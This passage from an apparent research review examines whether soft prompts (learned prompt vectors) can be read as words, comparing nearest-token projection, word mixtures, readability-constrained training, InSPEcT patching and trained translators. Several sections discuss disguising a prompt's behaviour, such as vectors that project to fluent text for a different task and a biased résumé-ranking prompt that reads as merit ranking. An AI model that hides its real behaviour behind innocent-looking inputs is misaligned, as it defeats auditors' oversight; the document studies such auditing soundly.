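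There is better evidence for the broader claim that a slight change to an input vector can redirect a model. In *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) trained 4,800 new word vectors for three models that connect text with images, one that generates images, one that detects objects and one that classifies pictures. They trained each vector to represent one of 40 visual concepts, starting at the embedding of an ordinary word and staying within a set distance of it. They used ten different starting words for each concept. Vectors that started at words unrelated to their concepts worked about as well as those that started at related words. In one example, the vector's nearest word is "cat", but the image generator produces a vase.

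Trabucco and colleagues found that these vectors act mainly on the final layers of the text encoder, the part of the model that processes the prompt. This fits the idea that a small difference at the input becomes a large one in later layers. They also tried to move the vectors from one model to another, using a linear map fitted to more than 40,000 words that the models share, but found that the vectors were specialised to the model they were trained on. The map should have preserved a vector's meaning if that meaning came from its position among the words, so it seems to depend instead on how the particular network computes.

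For text models, the closest evidence is the exception in Zhang and colleagues' study, their sixth model, which was a version of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS with a prompt for mathematics. The prompt's vectors barely changed direction in training, with a cosine similarity of 0.999 to their starting words. Yet training greatly increased how much the prompt closed the gap between the model's next-token predictions and those of the version trained by reinforcement learning, from 2 per cent to 86.8 per cent. Since most of the trained vectors still project to their starting words, a prompt made of those words would probably close only about 2 per cent of the gap.

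Cosine similarity ignores length, so the vectors may have grown or shrunk, and 256 small changes can add up to a large one. Still, the result shows that a prompt's effect can change greatly while its vectors point in almost the same directions as before.

### The space between words

Patel and colleagues suggest, but don't test, another reason why a vector that maps to one word may act like a different instruction. A transformer receives only the embeddings of vocabulary tokens during training, so it never learns how to respond to the vectors in between. They expect the space there to be "highly jagged and unruly".

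The space between words is at least usable. Sedov, Kadamba and Hachalli Karanam (2024) report that models can work effectively with tuned embeddings from different parts of the embedding space, including completely new regions. Prompt tuning would also hardly work if the space were chaotic, because gradient descent needs slopes to follow. So the model doesn't produce nonsense as soon as a vector leaves a word. "Jagged" more plausibly means that the model's behaviour changes quickly and in unexpected directions, which is what Trabucco and colleagues observed.

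But this kind of sensitivity doesn't require gaps in the training data. Trabucco and colleagues compare their vectors to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a network give a wrong answer. In computer vision, these attacks traditionally change an image's pixels, and image models are trained on pixel values across the whole range. If networks are oversensitive even to pixel changes, the gaps between words can't be the whole explanation. A direct test would train two language models that differ only in whether random noise is added to their embeddings, then check whether soft prompts for the model trained with noise are harder to disguise as unrelated text.

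### Do soft prompts lie outside natural language?

Patel and colleagues also argue that a learned vector will usually be far from any word, because the vocabulary is tiny compared with the embedding space. Splitting each of GPT-2 Large's 1,280 embedding dimensions in two would create 2^1,280 regions, but the model has only about 50,000 tokens. Replacing a distant vector with its nearest word therefore loses a lot of information.

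Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues make the strongest claim of this kind in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* (2023). They report that soft prompts lie in different regions of the embedding space from natural language, so comparing them directly with words may be misleading. The abstract of their workshop paper doesn't give the distances or name the models. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) repeats the claim, describing soft prompts as "out of distribution" compared with the vocabulary's embeddings.

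Learned prompts vary in how close they lie to words. Five of Zhang and colleagues' six models had vectors far from even their nearest words. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, an informal project write-up, describes a prompt trained to make a model's answers concise. Its top matches were "London" and unrelated Bengali, Chinese and Korean words, all with a cosine similarity of about 0.09, which is low enough that the matches are accidental. But the GPT-OSS prompt pointed in almost the same direction as its starting words, and the arithmetic prompts for Qwen3-VL lay close to the musical symbol they all projected to.

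The differences may come partly from the training set-up. Sedov and colleagues found that the starting distribution strongly affects where tuned embeddings end up, and a prompt that starts far from real words may never approach them. The distance between ordinary words also matters, because a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the nearest word would be less remarkable if many words had no closer neighbour themselves. The evidence therefore supports the claim that some soft prompts are far from every word, which is narrower than what Bailey and colleagues claim.

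A soft prompt can be wayward without being far from word embeddings. Khashabi and colleagues' prompts stayed close to the embeddings of their target texts and still performed unrelated tasks. Kongsomjit and colleagues cite Bailey and colleagues as support for this finding, but Bailey and colleagues' result is quite different. Distance may explain why the nearest word is a poor summary of some prompts. For prompts that stay close to their words, the explanation has to come from how the model responds to small differences.

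### Meaning spread over several vectors

Nearest-token projection maps each vector to a token separately. If part of a prompt's content is in the relations between its vectors, this method will miss it, just as looking at each word of a sentence in isolation misses who did what to whom.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution*, looked for such relations by treating each prompt as a cloud of points. They connected points that lie within a certain distance of each other, increased that distance step by step, and recorded how long separate clusters survived before merging. The average survival time correlated strongly with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.866, where 1 is perfect agreement). But clusters survive longer when the points are further apart, and the vectors start close together, so training may simply spread them out while it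 raises accuracy. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the spacing carries any content.

In the GPT-OSS experiment, Zhang and colleagues first let only the tokens of the model's answer attend to the soft prompt, and the prompt kept 80 per cent of its effect. Then, at the fifth layer, they gave every answer token the same average of what the answer tokens normally draw from the prompt, and the effect fell to 28 per cent. So different parts of the answer draw different information from the prompt, rather than all receiving the same information, and a single word per vector can't describe this. The test supports the idea that meaning is spread across a prompt but doesn't prove it, because it doesn't identify which vectors supply which information. It also covers only one prompt, and Zhang and colleagues report no confidence intervals.

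Spreading an instruction across many vectors isn't necessary for waywardness, and neither is distance. Trabucco and colleagues redirected models with a single new word, and Kuratov and colleagues found that many different single vectors can store the same text equally well. Zhang and colleagues' prompt recovered 90.0 per cent of the improvement in test scores with 32 vectors, against 93.1 per cent with 256.

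The same study suggests that some vectors may not act like any short instruction. The GPT-OSS prompt made the model more likely to write "But" and "Check" and less likely to write "So" and "Thus", so that it questioned intermediate results instead of moving on. Zhang and colleagues gave the model a written version of this behaviour: "question it and check it before moving on." The instruction closed 2.1 per cent of the gap, compared with 86.8 per cent for the vectors, and a longer version did slightly worse. They conclude that a soft prompt doesn't learn a message that can be put into words. But they tried only two handwritten instructions for one prompt, which is too few to establish that, and a systematic search might find a better wording.

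## Do better word matching or training for readability solve the problem?

Nearest-token projection matches each vector to a single word. To improve on this, some researchers keep the trained vector and look for a better match using several words, whole sentences or words in context. Others change the training so that the prompt consists of real words from the start.

### Mixtures of words

An ordinary token puts a weight of 1 on one row of the embedding matrix and 0 on every other row. *Is Continuous Prompt a Combination of Discrete Prompts?* (Ju, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) lets a vector put some weight on every row. Its combination hypothesis is that, for any learned vector p, some weighted sum of word embeddings is at least as close to p as the nearest single word is.

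In this form the hypothesis can't fail, because a weight of 1 on the nearest word already gives a distance of exactly Δ. Their argument also shows that an exact match usually exists. Their model has 30,522 tokens and 768 numbers per vector, so there are normally infinitely many weightings that add up to p. Finding one is therefore weak evidence of what p means. In the toy vocabulary with "good" at (1, 0), "bad" at (0, 1) and "the" at (0.4, 0.4), the vector (0.5, 0.4) equals both 0.5 × "good" plus 0.4 × "bad" and 1 × "the" plus 0.1 × "good". The first mixture looks like a lukewarm review and the second like a filler word.

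Ju and colleagues therefore add a second criterion, based on what the model does. They train the list of weights r to minimise

loss(r) = ‖rE − p‖ + γ × average of [r(e) × KL(M(p, x), M(e, x))]

Here E is the embedding matrix and r(e) is the weight on word e. M(p, x) is the model's prediction for task input x given the learned vector, and M(e, x) is its prediction given the word e instead. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two sets of predictions differ and is zero when they are identical. A word can therefore keep a large weight without a large KL penalty only if the model predicts much the same with that word as with the vector. The method sets γ to 0.09, considers only the 1,500 most frequent tokens in the task's data, allows no negative weights, and adds a separate penalty that pushes most weights towards zero.

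They tested this on BERT-base, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words, with three learned vectors placed around the slot for the answer. The tasks were SST-2, AGNews, IMDB film reviews and Amazon product reviews, with 100 training examples per class. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Soft prompt | Random baseline | Nearest words | Mixture fitted to the soft prompt | Mixture trained on the labels alone |
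|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 78.4 | 49.9 | 49.9 | 75.2 | 76.6 |
| IMDB | 71.5 | 51.8 | 50.1 | 66.8 | 78.2 |
| Amazon | 78.1 | 50.4 | 50.1 | 69.7 | 77.7 |
| AGNews | 86.5 | 39.7 | 49.6 | 74.2 | 85.0 |

The fitted mixture kept between 70 and 89 per cent of the soft prompt's gain over the random baseline, while the nearest words kept none of it on the three review tasks. The mixture seems to pass the substitution test, but it is still a set of vectors and can't be typed as a prompt, because its words have fractional weights, such as 0.33 for "quality".

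The mixtures were also barely closer to the soft prompts than single words were. The average squared distance fell from 0.0026 to 0.0025 on SST-2 and from 0.0047 to 0.0043 on AGNews, so their good scores must come mostly from the behavioural part of the loss. A mixture can also do the task without any reference to the soft prompt. For the last column, Ju and colleagues trained the weights directly on the correct answers, and the resulting mixtures beat the fitted ones on all four datasets. Tuning 1,500 weights is itself a kind of prompt tuning, with more adjustable numbers than the 768 in the vector, so a high score doesn't show that the words describe what the soft prompt learned.

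Two other experiments give better evidence that the words themselves matter. Ju and colleagues first kept only the five words with the largest weights for each vector and trained new weights for them on the labels. Accuracy was 70 to 79 per cent, 7 to 18 points higher than with five random words. They also transferred the weights to larger or different models. A vector from BERT-base is useless to a model with different embeddings, but the same weights can be applied to that model's own word vectors. Averaged over the four tasks and three target models, the transferred mixtures scored 75 per cent, against 58 for the nearest words and 62 for random prompts. Only the words and their weights are transferred, so at least some of the soft prompt's content survives in that form.

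Ju and colleagues also tested the method on vectors whose words they knew, using three written prompts of three words each. When the right answer was "What", the method put 41 per cent of the weight on it. For "exactly", it put less than 1 per cent on the word itself and more than 20 per cent on "completely". For "cat", it produced a jumble, which they say is because "cat" doesn't help to rate films. So the method recovers what matters to the task on the examples it uses, and it can miss a word that is in the prompt. An auditor looking for a bias that shows up only in unusual cases would need those cases in the data.

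The words with the largest weights for one SST-2 vector were "quality", "drama", "dark", "taste" and "material". For one AGNews vector they were "Free", "than", "toward", "Chief" and "likely". A reader might guess that the first vector relates to judging something, but would be unlikely to connect the second with sorting news.

Still, the first kind of list prompted a useful experiment. The word "taste" led Ju and colleagues to suspect that the prompt makes the model respond to any expression of approval, even one that isn't about a film. They added "The food tastes delicious" to unfavourable film reviews and "The food tastes unpalatable" to favourable ones. With a prompt trained on the full dataset, accuracy fell from 87 to 3 per cent. But all three sentences they tried contain listed words and contradict the review. They didn't test a contradictory sentence without those words, so it's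 unclear whether the lists predicted this weakness or whether any contradictory sentence would have made the prompt fail.

### Sentences in place of word lists

Chen, Li and He (2024), in *Concept Based Continuous Prompts for Interpretable Text Classification*, object that the words in these lists are "just listed without organic combination" and mixed with filler. Adding more words to the vocabulary doesn't raise accuracy much. A weighted sum also has no word order, so "cheap but not good" and "good but not cheap" would produce the same sum.

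Their alternative builds the prompt from sentences. They ask GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to describe each class, for instance with "describe what a positive review looks like", and remove label words from the answers. They then greedily select sentences that differ from one another and together represent the rest. A text encoder turns each selected sentence into a vector, and the prompt is a weighted mixture of these vectors. Training adjusts both the weights and the vectors so that the model's predictions match the correct labels and the predictions it makes with the original soft prompt.

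On BERT-Large with a single prompt vector, the sentence mixture averaged 75.2 per cent on SST-2, 80.1 on IMDB and 77.1 on AGNews across five training-set sizes. The original soft prompt averaged 77.3, 77.6 and 78.0, and the 1,500-word method averaged 75.1, 77.6 and 77.4. These differences are too small to show that any of the three is better.

The sentences are easier to read. For a news story about a swimmer's gold medal, one of the top three is "Profiles of athletes and their journeys to success." But GPT-4o wrote the sentences from the class names, not from the soft prompt, so anyone who knew those names could have written similar descriptions of sports news. The procedure can't reveal a habit of the soft prompt that the class names don't suggest, such as filing stories about football clubs' finances under sports.

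Training also changes the sentence vectors, but each keeps its original sentence as a label however far it has moved. Khashabi and colleagues exploited the same gap between label and behaviour with single words. Chen and colleagues offer a lemma to show that the decomposition is always possible, but it allows the sentence vectors to take any values, including a copy of the soft prompt, so it guarantees nothing about sentences.

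Their accuracy figures come from running the tuned vectors, and they don't compare these with the accuracy from using the sentences as a written prompt. They also compare the sentences' weights with those a simple classifier learns from the same sentences. On SST-2, the correlation is 0.76 for the top three sentences but 0.48 for the top ten, a drop they attribute to noise. Even the top sentence can be a poor match. For a story about a record oil price, it was "Breaking news on mergers and acquisitions."

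### Training a prompt to be readable

If the optimiser can use only real words, its result needs no decoding. The words are the prompt itself, so they pass the substitution test by definition, but a person may still be unable to make sense of them.

Wen and colleagues introduced PEZ, an early gradient-based method of this kind, in the 2023 paper *Hard Prompts Made Easy*. Gradient descent takes small steps, but there is no small step from one word to the next, so PEZ keeps a continuous vector in the background. At each step it finds the word nearest to that vector, computes the gradient as if that word were the prompt, and applies the gradient to the vector.

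Suppose the background vector in the toy vocabulary is (0.6, 0.5), where the nearest word by straight-line distance is "the". If the gradient at "the" is (−1, 1) and the step size is 0.2, the background vector moves to (0.8, 0.3), and the nearest word becomes "good". Many smaller steps can add up to a change of word in the same way. The final prompt is text that anyone can type, but it may not make sense, because PEZ optimizes it only for task performance.

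Patel and colleagues tried to add sense to the objective. A trainable prompt, in their framework, should be faithful, meaning that its text accounts for what the vectors do, and scrutable, meaning that a person can understand the text. They measure scrutability by perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text easy to predict. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Their objective is

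J = task loss + λ × perplexity of the nearest words

where λ sets the importance of readability and GPT-2 XL supplies the probabilities. They deliberately avoid pulling the prompt towards handwritten examples, because they want a method for tasks where nobody knows how to write a good prompt.

Patel and colleagues planned to optimise J with PEZ, but on BoolQ, PEZ did no better than no prompt even without the readability penalty, so they never added the penalty. In prompts of 5 and 20 tokens, PEZ's words were even harder to predict than the tokens nearest to an ordinary soft prompt.

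Patel and colleagues then turned to RLPrompt, in which a frozen language model with a small trainable part proposes prompts made of words rather than soft prompts. Reinforcement learning rewards the proposals that raise accuracy. They added perplexity to the reward and tested the result on SST-2 with DistilGPT2, a small model.

| Prompt length | Reward | Accuracy (%) | Sample prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
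| 5 | Accuracy only | 81 | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
| 5 | Accuracy and a small perplexity term | 71 | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
| 5 | Perplexity only | 50 | Site Style Set Style : |
| 15 | Accuracy only | 78 | Platform Offline Remote Student Station … |
| 15 | Accuracy and a small perplexity term | 69 | "Site", "Manager" and "State", each repeated |
| 15 | Perplexity only | 50 | "Options", then "Info" repeated |

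Patel and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and performance. Performance clearly fell, by nine or ten points, but interpretability barely improved. The words became more common, though many were oddly from computing, and none of the prompts mentions films or opinions. Repeating "Info" easily lowers perplexity, because a model gives a word a higher probability after seeing it several times. The researchers acknowledge that perplexity may be a poor measure of what people find readable.

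There is also little evidence for a law. It comes from small models and, on SST-2, from a single setting that gave weight to both goals. In a second task, rewriting Yelp reviews in another style, the penalty lowered the score for preserving content by about 10 per cent. The prompts changed from fragments like "Ggrated" to ordinary words like "description", but the words still didn't form a consistent message. When Patel and colleagues raised the weight on perplexity to 1, the search made no progress on the task.

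A better measure of fluency wouldn't solve the problem either. Khashabi and colleagues' prompts could project to fluent instructions for the wrong task. An objective that rewards only accuracy and fluency could produce the same result, at least for soft prompts, because neither requires the text to describe the task.

### Image patches as a second dictionary

In vision-language models, image patches enter as vectors in the same space as the word embeddings, so a learned vector can be matched to either a patch or a word. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* also ran the substitution test with the nearest image patches. The average score was 5.3, below the bare model's 8.9, and on three datasets the model produced no usable detections. The paper nevertheless reports that the patches, too, retain most of the gain.

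The test covers only vectors from the main set-up, where the text query names the objects to find. These vectors don't need to repeat the names, and the experimenters think they act as general instructions. The vectors whose nearest patches showed the object came from the other set-up, where the query doesn't name it.

The substitution test therefore covered only unrecognisable patches. Running it on the vectors trained without names, whose patches were recognisable, would show whether a patch that looks right to a person also works for the model.

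The gain from text tokens may also be weaker evidence than it looks. Where a vector's nearest token is still the space it started from, replacing the vector with that token just restores the starting prompt. The comparison doesn't include untrained spaces in the same position, so part of the gain over the bare model could come from the extra spaces or from chance.

Even a solid result might not carry over to text-only models. They have no image patches, so a vector that stands for an aircraft has no picture of an aircraft to match. Many text tasks also consist of an operation, such as adding numbers or answering yes or no, and it's hard to imagine a patch for that. In the detection experiments, the image and the names of the objects stay in the input, so the learned vectors only refine a task the model already has, whereas a soft prompt for text classification often has to supply the whole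 task.

### Words in context

Above the input layer, a word's vector depends on its context, so "bank" gets different vectors in "river bank" and "bank loan". *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) argues that these contextual vectors are a better dictionary than the embedding matrix.

LatentLens builds a dictionary by running about three million image captions through a language model and saving the vectors of their words at eight layers, with at most 20 versions of each vocabulary token. Given an unknown vector, it finds the saved vectors with the highest cosine similarity and returns their words and captions. For example, an image patch showing a building matched "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories. The method takes about two hours of GPU time per model, plus about eleven hours to build the dictionary. A dictionary with 1 per cent of the entries did nearly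 as well.

Krojer and colleagues tested LatentLens on visual tokens, the vectors that stand for image patches, in 15 vision-language models. They counted a token as interpretable if GPT-5 judged that at least one of the five closest words fitted the patch. GPT-5's judgments agreed substantially with people's on 1,020 cases. LatentLens found 68 per cent of visual tokens interpretable, compared with 32 per cent for nearest-token projection and 24 per cent for the logit lens, which instead uses the matrix that turns a model's final vectors into predictions of the next word.

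The difference arises because visual tokens that had just entered the language model were most similar to text vectors from its middle layers, often the eighth or sixteenth. A vector can therefore enter the model already resembling a word in context, and comparing it with a table of words without context will miss much of its content. Soft prompts enter at the same place and might behave the same way, but Krojer and colleagues did not test this and mention soft prompts only as a possible future use.

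A side experiment by Krojer and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. The component that produced their visual tokens had been trained to help the model write image captions. When they trained it instead to make the model answer a question about position with the single word "top" or "bottom", the share of interpretable tokens dropped by around 30 per cent, and those that still counted as interpretable matched a few generic words such as "upper" and "background". Most of the soft prompts in the word-matching studies were trained in much the same way, to produce a one-word label.

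The words matched to a soft prompt would also be harder to check. The judge in these tests could look at the image patch and see whether "clocks" was right, but a soft prompt doesn't come from an image. The dictionary would need instructions in place of captions, and someone would have to run the matched sentences as written prompts to see whether they have the same effect. Krojer and colleagues say they did not study, even for images, whether the words they found affect what the model does.

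A larger dictionary would not rule out deliberate disguise either. Khashabi and colleagues' argument about the region around a word holds for any finite set of reference points, whether they are 50,000 bare words or millions of words in context. The regions get smaller, but each still contains infinitely many vectors. A trainer who knew the dictionary could steer a vector toward one of its entries, and no one has yet measured how much that would reduce accuracy.

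## Can a language model describe what a soft prompt does?

A dictionary of words, sentences or image patches can only return its existing entries. A language model can write new sentences and already responds to the learned vectors in some way, so perhaps it can describe them. Researchers call such a description a verbalization. They have tried to get one by copying a model's internal states into a question, training a separate translator, or simply asking the model.

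### Copying hidden states into a question

At each layer, a transformer has one vector, called a hidden state, for every position in its input. The next layer computes from these hidden states. *Patching* means copying hidden states from one run of a model into another. In 2024, Ghandeharioun and colleagues built Patchscopes, a general framework for patching.

To read a soft prompt this way, a researcher feeds its vectors to the model and saves the hidden states at one layer, say the sixth. The researcher then runs the model on an ordinary text that ends with a row of placeholders, such as the letter x, one for each vector in the soft prompt. When this run reaches a chosen layer, say the thirteenth, the saved states replace those of the placeholders:

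state of placeholder i at layer 13 ← state of soft-prompt vector i at layer 6

The run then continues as usual, and the model generates text after the placeholders. The text before the placeholders should make a description the natural continuation. The copied states have already passed through several layers, so they can reflect how the model combines the vectors, which nearest-token projection ignores.

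Ramati, Gottesman and Geva adapted patching to soft prompts in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, an October 2024 preprint published with further tests in 2025. Their method, InSPEcT, uses three short task descriptions with class labels, such as "Identify the emotion expressed in this text: joy, sadness, anger, fear", and puts the placeholders where a fourth would go. None of the three describes a task under test. If the model treats the states copied into the placeholders as a task, it should describe that task in the same format.

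The tasks were the five from the waywardness experiment. For each one, Ramati and colleagues trained soft prompts of 7, 14, 28 and 56 vectors, mainly on Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. They saved versions throughout training, so they could compare descriptions of weak and strong prompts. They scored each description in two ways:

- **Class rate** is the share of the task's labels that appear in the description. If a description for film reviews contains "positive" but not "negative", its class rate is 0.5.
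- **ROUGE-1** measures how many words the description shares with the closest of 8 to 10 reference descriptions, after removing words like "the" and "of".

The best descriptions contained every label and had a ROUGE-1 of 0.8 to 0.9. A 14-vector prompt for SST-2 produced the description "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". No projection of an ordinarily trained prompt had produced a complete, correct sentence like this about its task.

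Both scores rose with the soft prompt's accuracy on its task, and longer prompts generally had better descriptions than shorter ones. Ramati and colleagues suggest this is because a longer prompt packs fewer features into each vector, but they didn't test it. The pattern was similar on two newer Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, except that scores dipped slightly among the most accurate prompts. They attribute this dip to the seven-vector prompts.

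High word overlap doesn't guarantee an accurate description. Four graduate students rated 218 descriptions for accuracy on a scale from 1 to 4, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap. Of the 36 descriptions with an overlap of at least 0.8, only four got the top rating, and half got a 2.

### What the set-up contributes

InSPEcT needs no training, but its results depend heavily on which layer the states are taken from and which layer they are inserted into. Kongsomjit and colleagues tried all 1,024 pairs of layers in the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and found that most produced nonsense. The search took about 25 minutes per task on a data-centre GPU, and they note that Ramati and colleagues don't say which pairs work best.

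Choosing the right description is a bigger problem than computing time. Kongsomjit and colleagues chose the pair whose descriptions best matched the known answers, but someone with an unfamiliar soft prompt has no known answer. That person would have up to 1,024 candidate descriptions and might pick the one that sounds most sensible, which could be wrong. They could instead run every description as a written prompt and keep the one that performs best, but that requires labelled examples of a task they are still trying to identify.

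The example descriptions also shape the answer. To check how much, Ramati and colleagues repeated the procedure with no text before the placeholders, and again with the meaningless phrase "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet". With no text, a soft prompt for AGNews produced "World! Business! Technology! Entertainment! Sports!" and eight more topics. The list includes all four correct labels, so the copied states must supply at least some of the content. But a list of 13 topics doesn't describe a task. The usual form, "Identify the … of a text", comes from the examples, which use the same wording.

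When the copied states contribute little, the output can repeat the examples instead of describing the soft prompt. Kongsomjit and colleagues applied InSPEcT to a soft prompt that sorts sentences by musical instrument. The output repeated "Identify the author of a given text: Shakespeare or Marlowe", which is nearly word for word one of Ramati and colleagues' handwritten examples. An auditor who didn't recognise the sentence could mistake it for a description of the soft prompt's task.

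Ramati and colleagues left TREC, a dataset for classifying questions, out of their results because the soft prompts were inaccurate and their descriptions were poor. This fits their finding that weak prompts get poor descriptions. Their published averages therefore cover only the four tasks on which the method worked at least partly.

Ramati and colleagues also tested a few accurate descriptions as written prompts, although they don't intend InSPEcT to produce replacements for soft prompts. On SST-2, accuracy fell from 90 per cent with the soft prompt to 75 per cent with the description, and on Subj it fell from 96 to 62 per cent. Guessing would give about 50 per cent on either task, so the descriptions kept roughly 60 and 25 per cent of the soft prompts' gain over guessing. On AGNews, accuracy fell from 95 to 8.4 per cent, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. That description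 was only a list of topics, and the model probably answered with something other than a label, since they note that the descriptions don't always lead it to produce one.

### Do the descriptions reveal shortcuts?

A description of a soft prompt would be most useful if it revealed something the prompt's trainer didn't intend. Ramati and colleagues looked for this with SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Some words in SNLI appear more often with one of the answers, so a model can learn to rely on those words instead of what the sentences mean.

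They trained ten soft prompts of 14 vectors and saved a copy of each after every one of the eight passes through the data. They also replaced the example tasks before the placeholders with a question about what features the task uses to assign each label. They then counted how often the answers contained words that an earlier study had identified as the strongest shortcuts. These words became more frequent from early in training, while randomly chosen words and the most common words in the outputs became slightly less frequent.

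They next checked whether the soft prompts made the model rely on these words. Suppose "outside" is a shortcut for "follows", and "follows" is the correct answer for 65 per cent of the examples that contain "outside". If the model answers "follows" for 70 per cent of them, its bias is five points. The bias was generally positive when the shortcut word appeared in the description, and centred on zero when it didn't. In a statistical test, the chance of such a difference arising with no real effect was about 3 in 100 billion.

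This is the best evidence that a verbalization can expose a habit the trainer didn't ask for, but it is weaker than the tiny probability suggests. The analysis pools versions of the same ten prompts from different stages of training, so its data points aren't independent. Training could also increase both the shortcut words and the bias even if the two aren't otherwise linked. Comparing prompts at the same stage would help rule this out. The researchers also had a list of shortcut words to look for. Without one, a person would have to guess which words in a loose description point to a bias.

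The descriptions for SST-5, the five-step film rating task, had a different problem. They often listed only "good", "bad" and "neutral". Ramati and colleagues suggest that the soft prompts may not capture the full range of ratings, because the model often confused "great" with "good" and "terrible" with "bad". But the model still answered "terrible" for 43 per cent of the reviews with that rating, so these descriptions left out a label it used regularly.

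### Training a translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a translator instead of searching over layers. The translator is a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, the same model that uses the soft prompts, with a small LoRA adapter. It takes a soft prompt's vectors as input and learns to write a description of its task. Training the translator requires many soft prompts whose tasks are known, and each soft prompt needs its own dataset.

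They built 5,500 small classification datasets with the help of another language model. Each has five related labels, such as "star, comet, galaxy, planet, nebula", and 100 sentences per label. They trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors on each dataset, which gave an average accuracy of 74 per cent. They then used nine-tenths of the soft prompts to train the translator to output the list of labels for each one.

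The translator recovered an average of 80 per cent of the labels for the remaining soft prompts. Its F1 score, which also penalises wrong labels, was 0.68. For a task about medicines, it wrote "antiviral, antibiotic, analgesic, antifungal, antiseptic, antibiotic", which includes four of the five labels and one wrong one. A random guess among thousands of possible topics would almost never produce such a list, so the translator must get the labels, or at least the topic, from the vectors. Lester and colleagues also found that answer labels often lie near the learned vectors, which supports this conclusion.

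InSPEcT scored zero on these soft prompts. That comparison is harsh, because a full search would have taken about 95 days. Kongsomjit and colleagues chose one pair of layers on a sample of 50 training tasks and used it for all the others. On the five older datasets the search was affordable, and InSPEcT did much better:

| Dataset | Translator: labels recovered (%) | Translator: F1 | InSPEcT: labels recovered (%) | InSPEcT: F1 |
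|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| SST-5 | 100 | 0.71 | 60 | 0.4 |
| Subj | 100 | 0.8 | 100 | 0.5 |
| AGNews | 100 | 0.57 | 100 | 0.44 |
| TREC | 83 | 0.62 | 16 | 0.18 |

The translator recovered most of the TREC labels, so InSPEcT's failure there doesn't prove that such prompts lack the labels. But Kongsomjit and colleagues trained soft prompts with two pieces of software and report each method's better result, so the two methods may have worked from different vectors.

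They also dispute that a soft prompt has to work well before anyone can read it. One prompt sorted sentences into "pity, empathy, compassion, mercy, sorrow" with only 41 per cent accuracy, yet the translator named all five labels. Another was 93 per cent accurate, but the translator gave its labels (GPS, lidar, braille, sonar and radar) as "model, google, braille, echolocation, sonar". They suspect that the small model can't always carry out the task that the vectors encode. A simpler explanation is that, as they acknowledge, the generated labels are sometimes very hard to tell apart, so a soft prompt could encode five near-synonyms perfectly and still score badly.

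### From labels to instructions

A second translator covered more varied tasks, such as summarising a text or writing questions about it. Its data came from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of tasks with written instructions, which provided 539 tasks for training and 96 for testing. The translator's target output was each task's instruction.

The results were much weaker. The translations scored 0.238 against the true instructions on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed. InSPEcT scored 0.143. Some translations were nearly right, while others got the form of the answer right but the task wrong. In one task, the model must decide whether one sentence could be the result of another and answer "plausible" or "not plausible". The translator reproduced both answers but described the task as judging explanations of a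 "plot hole or inconsistency".

Kongsomjit and colleagues then ran the substitution test. For each of the 96 test tasks, they sampled ten translations, tried each as a written prompt on the task's training examples, and kept the best one. They compared the model's outputs with the correct ones, again by ROUGE-L. The soft prompts scored about 0.70 and the selected translations 0.22, which gives the figure of 32 per cent. Without this selection step, the translations scored 0.18, or about 26 per cent.

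The 32 per cent is a ratio of raw scores, so it includes whatever the model would score without knowing the task. InSPEcT's descriptions kept 13 per cent of the soft prompts' score and apparently beat a generic prompt that says nothing about the task, so the generic prompt can't have scored above roughly 0.09. The translations therefore kept somewhere between 21 and 31 per cent of the soft prompts' gain over the generic prompt.

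But even a perfect description wouldn't have done much better. When Kongsomjit and colleagues ran the original written instructions as prompts, the average score was 0.236, apparently on the training tasks. On the test tasks, a quarter of the translations matched or beat the true instruction. So the instructions also lacked most of what the soft prompts added. Part of that may be the exact form of the answers, because ROUGE-L gives "The answer is A" a lower score when the dataset has "A". The test therefore shows that the translations carry about as much useful information as an ordinary task description, which works much less well than a soft prompt.

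The translations also worked on GPT-4o-mini, a closed OpenAI model, with no loss of performance. This is a practical advantage because a soft prompt normally can't be moved between models.

### Reading the vectors or guessing the task

A translator that recognises a few words can fill in the rest from its general knowledge. Kongsomjit and colleagues ran the general translator on seven classification datasets it had never seen, and it named the labels in six. For Subj, it correctly gave the labels as subjective and objective, but it described the text to classify as an "Amazon food product review", and nothing in the task concerns food or Amazon. For TREC, it added an instruction to output a city's name. A person who didn't know the datasets couldn't tell which details were invented.

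*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines the same question for methods that describe hidden states in general. It reports strong performance on a common test of these methods without any access to the internal states of the model under study. The descriptions also often reflected the describing model's knowledge of the world more than that of the model under study.

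Shortcuts are harder to describe because the translator can't guess them from the labels. It learns to output the dataset's label list or instruction, which never mentions what a soft prompt picked up by accident, so training doesn't reward it for reporting shortcuts. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator extracts "what" the task is and not "how" the model solves it. Given the biased résumé-ranking prompt in Khashabi and colleagues' scenario, it would probably write that the task is to rank applicants by merit.

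Kongsomjit and colleagues propose, but haven't tried, new training tasks that combine several known sub-tasks, so that the target text can list the steps. A more direct version for auditing, which they also haven't tried, would be to plant a known bias in some of the soft prompts, include it in those prompts' descriptions, and check whether the translator can detect a type of bias it wasn't trained on.

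One way to measure how much of a description is guesswork is to generate it again without the vectors. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* uses this control for object detection. With the vectors, the procedure produced written prompts that matched the best dedicated prompt search, which averaged 12.5 points against 11.3 for a handwritten prompt. Because the model also saw the training images, only the gap between the two runs would show that it read the vectors.

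### Asking what a new word means

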